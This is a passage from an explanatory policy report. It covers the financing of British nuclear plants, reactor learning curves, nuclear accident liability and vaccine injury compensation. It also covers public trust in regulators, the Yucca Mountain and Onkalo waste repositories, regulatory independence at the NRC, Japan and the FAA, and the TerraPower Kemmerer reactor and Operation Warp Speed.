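But customers paid for that protection, because the investors wanted a return of about 9 percent for taking the risk. The auditors calculated in 2017 that if the government had financed the plant at a 6 percent return, construction could have run 75 to 100 percent over budget before customers paid as much as under the contract. At the government's borrowing cost, then about 2 percent, the overrun could have reached at least 400 percent. With the overrun now at around 100 percent, public finance at 6 percent would have cost customers about as much as the contract or slightly more, and at 2 percent it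 would still have cost them much less. The comparison is rough, because long delays also add to the cost and the government might have controlled the builders less firmly than investors with their own money at stake.

The contract also deterred other investors. Developers were working on four more British plants in early 2017, but by the end of 2022 only Sizewell C was left. Hitachi wrote off £2 billion when it gave up its project in Wales, and EDF refused to sign another deal like Hinkley's.

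The government therefore used a regulated asset base for Sizewell C, in Suffolk. It also bought 44.9 percent of the company and agreed to lend it up to £36.6 billion. The National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026) describes, in 2024–25 prices, how the deal divides the cost.

| Final construction cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to £40.5 billion | Customers repay the investment with a return; investors and customers share any saving equally |
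| £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion | Investors and customers each bear half of the overrun |
| Above £47.7 billion | A minister can let the company charge customers more, provide public money or end the project |

If the cost reached £47.7 billion, for example, the overrun would be £7.2 billion, and the company could add only half of it to the sum on which customers pay a return. Investors would bear the other half, and taxpayers would bear part of that because the government is the largest shareholder.

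The National Audit Office's main worry is that private investors have only a modest reason to keep Sizewell's costs down. If the cost rises from £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion, their total profit grows from £9.7 billion to £10.7 billion. They wait about three and a half years longer for it, so their annual return falls, but only from 12 or 13 percent to about 11 percent. (These returns are higher than Hinkley's 9 percent partly because Sizewell has borrowed most of its money, which raises the return on the shares.) The government argues that private investors will manage the project better than the state would. To justify what they cost, the investors need to save £3.9 billion and avoid two years of delay, and the National Audit Office says there may have been cheaper ways to improve management.

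Public money itself has a clearer benefit. According to the same audit, using it instead of financing everything privately improved the project's value to society by about £21 billion, enough to turn an expected loss into a gain.

Sizewell's electricity may still cost customers more than Hinkley's. The expected price is £131 to £155 per megawatt-hour, even after the government returns its profit on the investment to customers. Interest rates have risen since 2016, and Hinkley's price doesn't include the overruns EDF is paying for. A typical household paid about £4 towards Sizewell in the first year and will pay around £20 a year in the 2040s. In the government's model, the savings to customers exceed the costs only from 2064 at the earliest, and many of the people paying now will have died by then.

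### Do reactors get cheaper with practice?

Governments often defend subsidies for a first plant by predicting that later ones will be cheaper. Workers make fewer mistakes the second time, suppliers already have their tools, and engineers can reuse earlier drawings.

From the 1970s, one state-owned utility in France built 58 reactors in a few standard types. Although these conditions should have been ideal for lowering costs, Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, estimated that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactor and the last. He called this "negative learning by doing". *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) still uses the French record to argue against expecting plants to get cheaper.

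Grubler had to estimate the cost of individual reactors from the utility's yearly spending. In 2012 France's national auditor published figures showing a smaller rise, from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first plant to between €1,370 and €2,060 for the last two. Much of the increase came when EDF moved to a larger or newer reactor type.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) looked beyond France in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose sharply in the United States, rose more mildly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology does not make rising costs inevitable.

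In a published reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight costs leave out interest, and so hide most of the cost of delay. They also objected that the study mixed early demonstration reactors with commercial ones, which makes later plants look better, and that no outsider had audited the South Korean figures. Another reply, by Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues, made a similar complaint about financing and overruns. Lovering and her co-authors answered that interest rates vary between countries and decades, so including interest would mix up the cost of borrowing with the difficulty of building a reactor.

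Both sides have a point about interest, because they are asking different questions. The five-year and 12-year plants in the example have the same overnight cost, so someone asking whether builders are using less labour and material should treat them as equal. But customers also pay the interest, so a government deciding whether to subsidise another plant should include it. The complaint about the South Korean data is more serious, because South Korea is the best evidence for falling costs.

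Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) offer a way to reconcile the evidence. Using French and American data, they found that costs fell when the same firm built the same model again, while experience with other models didn't help. The EPR, the design used at Hinkley and Sizewell, fits this finding. The French and Finnish projects each took 14 years longer than planned. Each country that built an EPR adapted the design to its own rules, so builders were mostly not repeating the same model.

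Sizewell is a better test. About 85 percent of its above-ground design is a copy of Hinkley's. Hinkley's detailed design was only about 10 percent complete when EDF decided to build it, whereas Sizewell could start with nearly all of the civil engineering drawings finished. The company expects to spend 22 percent less than the lowest current estimate for Hinkley, but it won't know whether it has succeeded until the late 2030s.

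### One design or several

If builders learn only by repeating a design, a government gets more from a subsidy by ordering many copies of one design than a few copies of several. Suppose the first reactor of any design costs $5 billion and the cost of each new reactor falls by 10 percent every time the number built doubles. Eight reactors would cost about $33 billion if they shared one design, compared with $38 billion for two copies each of four designs.

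The extra $5 billion buys protection against choosing a bad design. In 2022 EDF found cracks in the cooling pipes of several French reactors, most of them newer standard models. Checks, repairs and delayed maintenance at times kept about half of the country's reactors offline. A country with four unrelated designs would have been less likely to lose so many reactors at once, though a cautious builder might still find $5 billion too much to pay for that protection.

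A sensible compromise is to support several designs through early engineering, licensing and small tests, while costs are low, and then pay to build one or two of them repeatedly. The United Arab Emirates committed to repeated builds from the start, ordering four identical reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. The first started up three years late, but all four were running by 2024.

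Ministers find it harder to commit to a series of plants than to a first one. With heavy state support, Russia built a floating reactor and China built an advanced gas-cooled one, but Sam and colleagues report that neither has ordered another of the same kind. Such a subsidy can still produce useful knowledge, but it has paid for the expensive first unit without leading to the cheaper later ones.

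### Who pays for an accident

An investor in a finished nuclear plant still faces the risk of an accident that costs more than the company is worth. American utilities and reactor makers said they wouldn't build without a limit on their liability, and Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Under the Act, the plant's owner pays for harm to the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also has to give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, though they still have to prove that the accident caused their harm.

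The money comes in two layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the rest, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The total is

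$$\$0.5\text{ billion}+95\times\$0.158\text{ billion}\approx\$15.5\text{ billion}.$$

A 5 percent surcharge on the second layer could raise this to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. The owners don't fund the second layer in advance. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

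The largest payout so far, about $71 million for Three Mile Island, came entirely from the first layer. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some families returned what they hadn't spent.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, its longest extension yet. It also raised coverage for Energy Department contractors involved in accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion (Morgan Lewis, 2024), but did not change the basic system.

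That system suits small reactors badly. A reactor under 100 megawatts doesn't join the shared layer and needs at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. A NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts and could carry a single $74 million policy, while the owner of one 100-megawatt reactor would need $500 million of insurance and would have to join the shared layer. Small reactors may well be safer, but the rule sets coverage by electrical output, which is a weak guide to how much harm a reactor could do.

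### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics say the cap lets the industry avoid the cost of its worst accidents. The damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, more than five times the American limit for one reactor. Even if an accident at three reactors counted as three incidents, as the Congressional Research Service assumes, the limit would be $47.8 billion.

The value of the cap to an owner is roughly

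$$p\times(D-L),$$

where $p$ is the yearly probability of a very bad accident, $D$ is the damage and $L$ is the limit. Take damage of $100 billion and a limit of $16 billion. If such an accident happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the subsidy is $840,000 per reactor each year. At once in 4,000 reactor-years, the worldwide record for meltdowns of any kind, it is $21 million.

Published estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even $21 million a year would add only about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a large reactor. But these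 estimates measure average losses, and a private insurer would charge much more than the average to cover a rare disaster that could bankrupt it, if it offered the cover at all.

Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act answer that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. The Act at least guarantees victims about $16 billion from the rest of the industry. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant couldn't pay the damages, and the government had to rescue it.

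This is a good defence of the shared pool but a weaker defence of the cap. Congress could keep the pool and still let victims pursue the remaining assets of a rich owner or a careless supplier. The industry replies that suppliers wouldn't sell equipment on those terms, which is hard to test because the cap has been in place for nearly 70 years.

The pool also does little to punish carelessness. In the second layer, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $158 million per reactor as everyone else. It does lose its plant, which may be worth billions, and owners probably fear that loss more than lawsuits. For the Energy Department's contractors, the Act makes the government pay all liability but lets it fine them for breaking safety rules, and managers who knowingly break them can face criminal charges. This separates compensation from punishment, so victims' payments don't depend on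 a contractor's wealth and the contractor still risks penalties.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

American vaccine policy goes further and takes most injury claims out of the ordinary courts. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and several companies stopped producing it. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Its fund is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. People who believe a vaccine hurt them must claim from the fund before they can sue, and they don't have to show that the company did anything wrong to receive compensation from it.

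The programme also makes it easier to prove what caused an injury, using a table of injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. Claims outside the table need medical evidence. The programme caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, but its fund usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails. The fund had paid out more than $5 billion by 2025.

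Victims of a reactor accident would need this kind of help, because cancer patients could rarely prove that radiation caused their illness. Congress has used a similar presumption for people who lived downwind of nuclear weapons tests, paying those who developed listed cancers. But the fund also pays many people whose illness had another cause.

A no-fault fund works for vaccines because serious injuries are rare but regular, so a small tax can cover them. Such a fund could not easily cover a single $100 billion accident. It also weakens the threat of lawsuits, which gives companies less reason to be careful, so patients have to rely more on the FDA.

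Whether injured people get help depends on the details of the compensation programme. Covid-19 vaccines came under a separate federal programme for emergencies, which gives people one year to claim, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and doesn't cover lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had received about 14,000 claims related to Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and had paid fewer than 100 of them.

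## Public trust and the independence of regulators

Compensation helps people after an accident, but those who live near a plant have to decide beforehand whether to believe the company and the regulator when they say it is safe.

### Why bad news counts for more

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from a study of 103 college students, which he describes in the data record *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). The students read 45 invented news events about a fictitious nuclear plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as falsified safety records, had a strong effect, while good news, such as a year without safety problems, had little. The only event that raised trust substantially was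 the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant.

Slovic attributed the difference partly to psychology, because an accident is a specific, visible event, while safe operation mostly means that nothing happens. But the students may also have been reasoning well. Suppose a well-run plant fails one inspection in 100 and a badly run plant fails one in ten. The odds that a plant is well run then rise by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90) after a pass and fall by a factor of ten after a failure. Even someone with no bias towards bad news would need about 24 passes to make up for one failure.

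Later studies found the same asymmetry, but also that people's earlier opinions matter. In the two surveys behind *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), reactions depended on whether the news was good or bad and how much people already trusted the nuclear or food industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect, but many Britons already disliked the technology, and people tended to interpret events in line with what they already believed. So a trusted regulator can probably survive some bad news, but good news does little to help a distrusted one. People were reacting to imagined events, though, and may behave differently in a real scandal.

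### Two places to bury nuclear waste

The federal government promised to collect used reactor fuel from American power companies, which have been waiting since 1998. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites for a permanent underground repository. In 1987, before the department had finished, Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him.

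The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. A court later made the NRC resume its review. By 2015 NRC staff had found that the repository met most safety requirements, although the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. The government had spent about $15 billion on the site, and it has since paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for leaving the fuel with them.

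Finland gave the municipality that would host its nuclear waste repository a veto that nobody could override. Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, studied four sites and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, for the repository, which it named Onkalo.

| Step | Yucca Mountain | Onkalo |
|---|---|---|
| Search begins | 1982 | 1983 |
| Choice of site | 1987, by Congress | 1999, by Posiva |
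| Local response | Nevada objects in 2002 and Congress overrides it | Eurajoki's council votes 20 to 7 in favour in 2000 |
| National approval of the site | 2002 | 2001 |
| Construction | Only an exploratory tunnel | Digging from 2004, construction licence in 2015 |
| Licence to operate | None | 22 October 2026 |

The Finnish licence is the world's first for a used fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, as OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports. Posiva still can't bury any fuel until the nuclear regulator, STUK, separately confirms that the facility is ready. Posiva had hoped to reach that point by the end of 2026, but gave no opening date when it received the licence.

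The veto alone may not explain the difference, because the two projects differed in many other ways. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) notes that Posiva belongs to the two power companies that produce the waste, so the same owners have had a reason to finish the repository for decades. Yucca Mountain depended on a federal department whose plans changed with the president. Eurajoki had hosted reactors since the 1970s and received property taxes from them, and Posiva helped to finance a home for its elderly residents. Nevada had been the site of nuclear weapons tests. The United States also has over 90,000 tonnes of used fuel to bury, many times as much as Finland.

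The result also depends on who holds the veto. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has supported finishing the licence review, while the state of Nevada has fought it. If American law, like Finland's, had required consent only from the local government, the county might have agreed. In north-west England in 2013, two borough councils voted to continue looking for a repository site, but Cumbria County Council voted no and ended the search there.

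### When one body promotes and polices

Local people who accept a plant in their area still rely on a regulator to refuse or close it if it is unsafe. They will find it harder to trust the regulator to do this if it is also trying to make the industry grow. This dual role also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power. In the early 1970s, public hearings revealed that some of the commission's own researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission claimed. Congress abolished the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* explains that the 1974 Act gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development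 to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

Attitudes were slow to change after the split, since the NRC began in 1975 with many of the old commission's staff. After the Three Mile Island accident four years later, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced some of the NRC's work.

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power in one ministry for much longer. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted it, and from 2001 the ministry's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated it. Officials sometimes left for jobs at power companies. In 2000 an inspector working for a contractor reported that Tokyo Electric, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had concealed damage at the plant, and regulators passed his name to the company. In 2008 Tokyo Electric calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres.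 It gave the agency that result on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami struck the plant. An investigation by Japan's parliament called the resulting nuclear disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and sits outside the industry ministry. Its staff generally can't return to jobs in ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority applies new standards to old plants, and in 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

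In aviation, the conflict of interest arose inside the regulated company. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve some work on its behalf, because they know the design well and it has too few engineers of its own. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The government's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. Each plan set out how the company would show that part of the aircraft met the rules.

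That work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe did not stop it from relying on one sensor. The company assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they approved the aircraft. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

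Investigators for a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had supervised the company far too weakly. They also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed how it works. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer appoints to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose important details of software that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it delegates their approval. This last requirement addresses MCAS most directly, but it works only if the FAA has engineers who can recognise a bad assumption.

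### The dispute over the NRC

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to send important regulations to the White House for review before issuing them. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term was due to run until 2029. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. It also quotes Seth Cohen, a lawyer who entered government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, telling Energy Department officials: "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

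Stein argues that people on both sides misunderstand the NRC's independence. He considers independence from the nuclear industry essential, but says the agency has never been wholly independent of the rest of the government. Presidents have always chosen the commissioners, for example, and Congress has always controlled the budget.

This distinction is useful but harder to maintain when the president promotes the industry. POWER reported that the order behind the NRC's new licensing deadlines also sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. A commissioner who expects to be fired for refusing a licence is under much the same pressure as an official of the old Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC's mission statement has also included enabling civilian nuclear technology since January 2025, following the ADVANCE Act.

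Staff losses are easier to measure than political pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 2,957 NRC employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) uses the GAO's figures to argue against calling this a purge, because nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned and the NRC had dismissed only four. Most of the officials and outside parties who spoke to the GAO weren't worried about safety or late reviews, but the auditors said it was too soon to judge whether faster methods had made up for the lost staff.

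Which staff left the NRC matters more than how many. Grist reported that losses were especially heavy in the reactor and materials safety teams and among people with at least ten years' experience. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). He also said at the hearing that the NRC was meeting its fast schedules partly because it was reviewing roughly one application at a time (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*).

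The White House's 2027 budget would remove another 196 full-time posts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but still provide for 2,606, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The agency had about 130 fewer people than that in June, so it could hire even after the cut, but replacing someone with 20 years of experience will take much longer than filling a post.

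The agency has also considered cutting yearly inspection hours by 40 percent, according to an internal proposal described in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), though officials said the resident inspectors would not be affected. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, compared the risk with Fukushima, where "self-inspections" by the plant's owner had missed problems.

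The rule of 17 November 2026 on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would remove another outside check. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop routinely reviewing licence renewals and the NRC's safety research. It would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA reports that the commissioners could still ask it for a particular study. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected the committee's mission.

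The NRC puts the savings at no more than about $390,000 a year, a tiny share of its budget of nearly $900 million. The better argument for the change is that experts shouldn't spend time on routine cases. But a committee that can only respond to questions is less likely to notice a problem that nobody at the agency has thought of. Losing the right to recommend regulations therefore seems more harmful than no longer reviewing routine renewals.

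According to FedScoop, the NRC says its reviews remain independent even when it reuses other departments' test data. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says that independence doesn't mean isolation and that the country's growing need for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In September 2026, the agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule.

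Delaying a nuclear reactor can lead to deaths as well as higher costs. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that air pollution from European power stations caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and about 3 for gas. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. During a year's delay, about 200 people would die if coal supplied that electricity, or about 20 if gas did. Power stations with better filters would do less harm, and licensing causes these deaths only if the reactor would otherwise have opened sooner.

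This is a good reason to remove wasted time, but issuing a permit four months early doesn't show that the NRC can lose experienced reviewers without missing dangers.

### Do independence and consent create trust?

Independence alone doesn't seem to make people support nuclear power. American support fell after Three Mile Island, although Congress had created a separate regulator five years earlier. In Japan, Asahi Shimbun polls found more people against restarting reactors than in favour for a decade after the Fukushima accident. In February 2023, 51 percent were in favour, the first majority since the accident. Japan's new regulator had been at work for more than ten years by then, but energy prices had just risen sharply, which more likely explains the timing. France built most of its reactors decades before it created a fully independent nuclear regulator in 2006. These examples mostly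 concern support for reactors, and people may support reactors because they want cheap electricity, even if they don't trust the regulator.

A stronger argument for independence is that it prevents some of the events that destroy trust. A regulator outside Japan's industry ministry would have had less reason to protect Tokyo Electric, and FAA engineers who checked Boeing's assumptions themselves might have questioned the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. If one scandal outweighs years of good news, preventing one does more for trust than publicity does. This benefit is hard to see in polls, which can't measure reactions to scandals that were prevented.

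The evidence that consent creates trust is weaker. The students in Slovic's study responded well to a citizens' board that could close a plant, but the board was hypothetical. In Finland, support was already higher in the two municipalities with nuclear plants than in the other two that Posiva studied, so some of the trust came before the vote. The veto still gave Eurajoki a reason to take part in the discussion, because its council could refuse at the end. Nevada had no such assurance, and fighting the project was its best way to stop it.

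Eurajoki's veto applied only to the original decision, so after 2001 its residents had to rely on the regulator, STUK. The Finnish government couldn't grant the operating licence without STUK's approval. Posiva changed the type of clay that would surround the waste, and STUK wanted evidence that the new clay would still work after tens of thousands of years. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* shows that the regulator missed its original deadline, the end of 2023, and needed three extensions, partly because of Posiva's changes. STUK gave its approval in August 2026.

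## How the tools work together: a reactor and a vaccine followed through the whole mix

Posiva had money, a site and a willing council, but still waited more than two years longer than planned for STUK to accept its clay. A project that depends on several tools can move only as fast as the slowest one. The reactor that TerraPower is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming, had federal money and a quick construction permit but ran short of fuel. The American Covid-19 vaccine programme funded nearly every step at once, and doctors were giving the first doses within a year.

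### Kemmerer, from grant to building site

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building the first full-scale plant of its Natrium design near a retiring coal plant. Liquid sodium carries heat from the 345-megawatt reactor to molten salt. The plant can store the hot salt in tanks and use it to raise output to 500 megawatts for more than five hours.

Federal money came first, through the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program. The Department of Energy launched it in May 2020 with $3.2 billion to spend over seven years on helping companies build commercial-scale reactors. Shenk (2026), in *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase*, puts the cost of the Kemmerer plant at $4 billion and the federal share at half. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute told Shenk that private investment probably wouldn't have come without the public money. Nobody can test that, but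 it is plausible for 2022, when TerraPower raised $830 million and had to match the federal grant dollar for dollar. It is less clearly true today, since Meta has signed a deal for eight more Natrium units.

Most of the dates below come from POWER Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction*. The completion window comes from the NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1, Construction Permit*.

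| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Energy Department selects Natrium and wants a plant running within seven years |
| November 2021 | TerraPower picks Kemmerer and aims to open in 2028 |
| April 2023 | The opening date has slipped to 2030, mainly for lack of fuel |
| 28 March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| 14 January 2025 | Wyoming grants its own permit for the parts outside the NRC's control |
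| April 2025 | The Energy Department conditionally promises TerraPower some fuel |
| 9 March 2026 | The NRC issues the construction permit |
| 23 April 2026 | Construction officially starts |
| September 2026 | Bechtel, the lead contractor, leaves |
| August 2030 to February 2031 | Completion window in the permit |
| Still to come | Operating licence and accident insurance |

TerraPower started talking to the NRC years before it applied. Its chief operations officer told Shenk that the two sides met more than 60 times before and during the review. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the early talks let the company find and settle regulatory questions while it was still refining the design, and gave the staff time to learn about an unfamiliar type of reactor.

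NRC staff finished their review of TerraPower's plant nine months earlier than originally scheduled. They credited a small core team, frequent audits and shorter paperwork. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process*, a legal commentary, also credits the plant's layout, which keeps the turbines and salt tanks well away from the reactor and so let the NRC concentrate on the nuclear part. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* reports TerraPower's argument that about two-thirds of the plant falls under Wyoming's oversight rather than the NRC's. In May 2025 the NRC let the company start building the turbine and storage area while the reactor review continued.

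Nobody asked to intervene, which also helped. The only hearing was the mandatory one, for which the commissioners sent nine written questions to the staff and the company. Kemmerer is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the NRC could license a reactor that people oppose.

### The missing fuel

Natrium runs on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which between 5 and 20 percent of the uranium is the readily fissile isotope uranium-235. Today's American reactors use uranium with up to 5 percent. When the Energy Department selected Natrium, the only commercial supplier of HALEU was a Russian state company.

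The government knew this, and in 2020 Congress authorised a programme to encourage American enrichment, according to Utility Dive. Centrus Energy, working under a $115 million cost-shared contract, was supposed to demonstrate production in Ohio by 2022. It began production in October 2023 and had made about 900 kilograms by the middle of 2025. X-energy, another company in the reactor programme, has a conditional promise of four tonnes, which is somewhat more than half of what its first core needs.

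TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, told POWER Magazine that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the company decided not to use Russian fuel, for business reasons and because of public opinion. It looked elsewhere, and in October 2024 agreed terms with ASP Isotopes, which plans an enrichment plant in South Africa. TerraPower would lend ASP Isotopes part of the construction money and buy all the HALEU the plant makes for ten years from 2028.

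The Energy Department also has some of its own HALEU to distribute. The National Association of Manufacturers' *DOE Allocates HALEU to 5 Advanced Reactor Developers* gives the planned total as 21 tonnes by mid-2026 and reports that 15 companies had applied. TerraPower was among the first five to get a conditional promise. The American Nuclear Society reported that in January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to a Centrus subsidiary and a newer company, General Matter, to develop HALEU enrichment in the United States. More than five years earlier, the department had chosen reactors that can't run without the fuel.

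General Matter still needs a licence from the NRC. World Nuclear News' *General Matter submits licence application for enrichment plant* (2026) describes an application of more than 1,000 pages for a site in Kentucky, submitted only in September. So one part of the policy mix depends on another that can't go ahead until the NRC grants a licence.

Fuel may not explain the whole delay. TerraPower had planned to apply for its construction permit in mid-2023 but filed about nine months late. It may have slowed down because it knew the fuel would be late, or it may have needed the time anyway. The nine months the NRC saved roughly made up for the late application but did not make the fuel available any sooner.

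### What the permit leaves open

Kemmerer is following the two-step licensing route, so the NRC hasn't yet decided whether the plant may operate. The commissioners wrote in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". One of the largest uncertainties is how sodium and molten salt would react if they leaked into each other inside the heat exchangers. TerraPower must report on its research into this every year, with the first report due by 31 December 2026. TerraPower's risk assessment won't cover earthquakes, fires, floods or high winds until the operating-licence stage.

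This lets the company pour concrete while it finishes the research. But the federal contribution is capped, so if the NRC required different heat exchangers in 2029, TerraPower and its investors would have to pay for them unless Congress agreed to cover the cost. The early start is worth more to a company that is confident about what the research will show.

Accident cover also comes later. The permit makes the operating licence conditional on proof of insurance and an indemnity agreement under the Price-Anderson Act. The plant is large enough that it must join the industry's shared pool.

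In September 2026, Bechtel, which had completed the Vogtle reactors, left TerraPower's project before taking on the full construction job. TerraPower has to find a new lead contractor, a problem no public tool dealt with. According to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026), about 200 Bechtel employees will move to other work. TerraPower told Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, that it still expects the plant to open in 2031. Even if it does, the government was paying partly for experience that would make the next plant cheaper, and some of that experience is leaving with Bechtel's staff.

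### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The health and defence departments jointly ran it and aimed for 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Developing a new vaccine had usually taken many years. Even the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, known for its speed, took about four.

Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, shows how the programme worked.

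| Date | Moderna's vaccine | Government support |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | |
| March 2020 | Phase 1 trial begins | Health secretary grants legal immunity for Covid-19 vaccines |
| April 2020 | | Up to $483 million for trials and factory expansion |
| May 2020 | Phase 2 begins | |
| July 2020 | Phase 3 begins, with phase 2 still running | Up to $472 million more |
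| August 2020 | | Order for 100 million doses at about $1.5 billion |
| November 2020 | First phase 3 results | |
| December 2020 | FDA authorises emergency use | Deliveries begin |

A company normally waits for good phase 2 results before it pays for a phase 3 trial, and for good phase 3 results before it builds much factory space. Waiting protects the company's money but adds nothing to the safety evidence, so a government that takes over the financial risk can remove the wait.

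Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working (both figures are illustrative). A company that builds during the trial wastes the factory 70 percent of the time. It breaks even only if having the factory ready early, in the cases where the vaccine works, is worth

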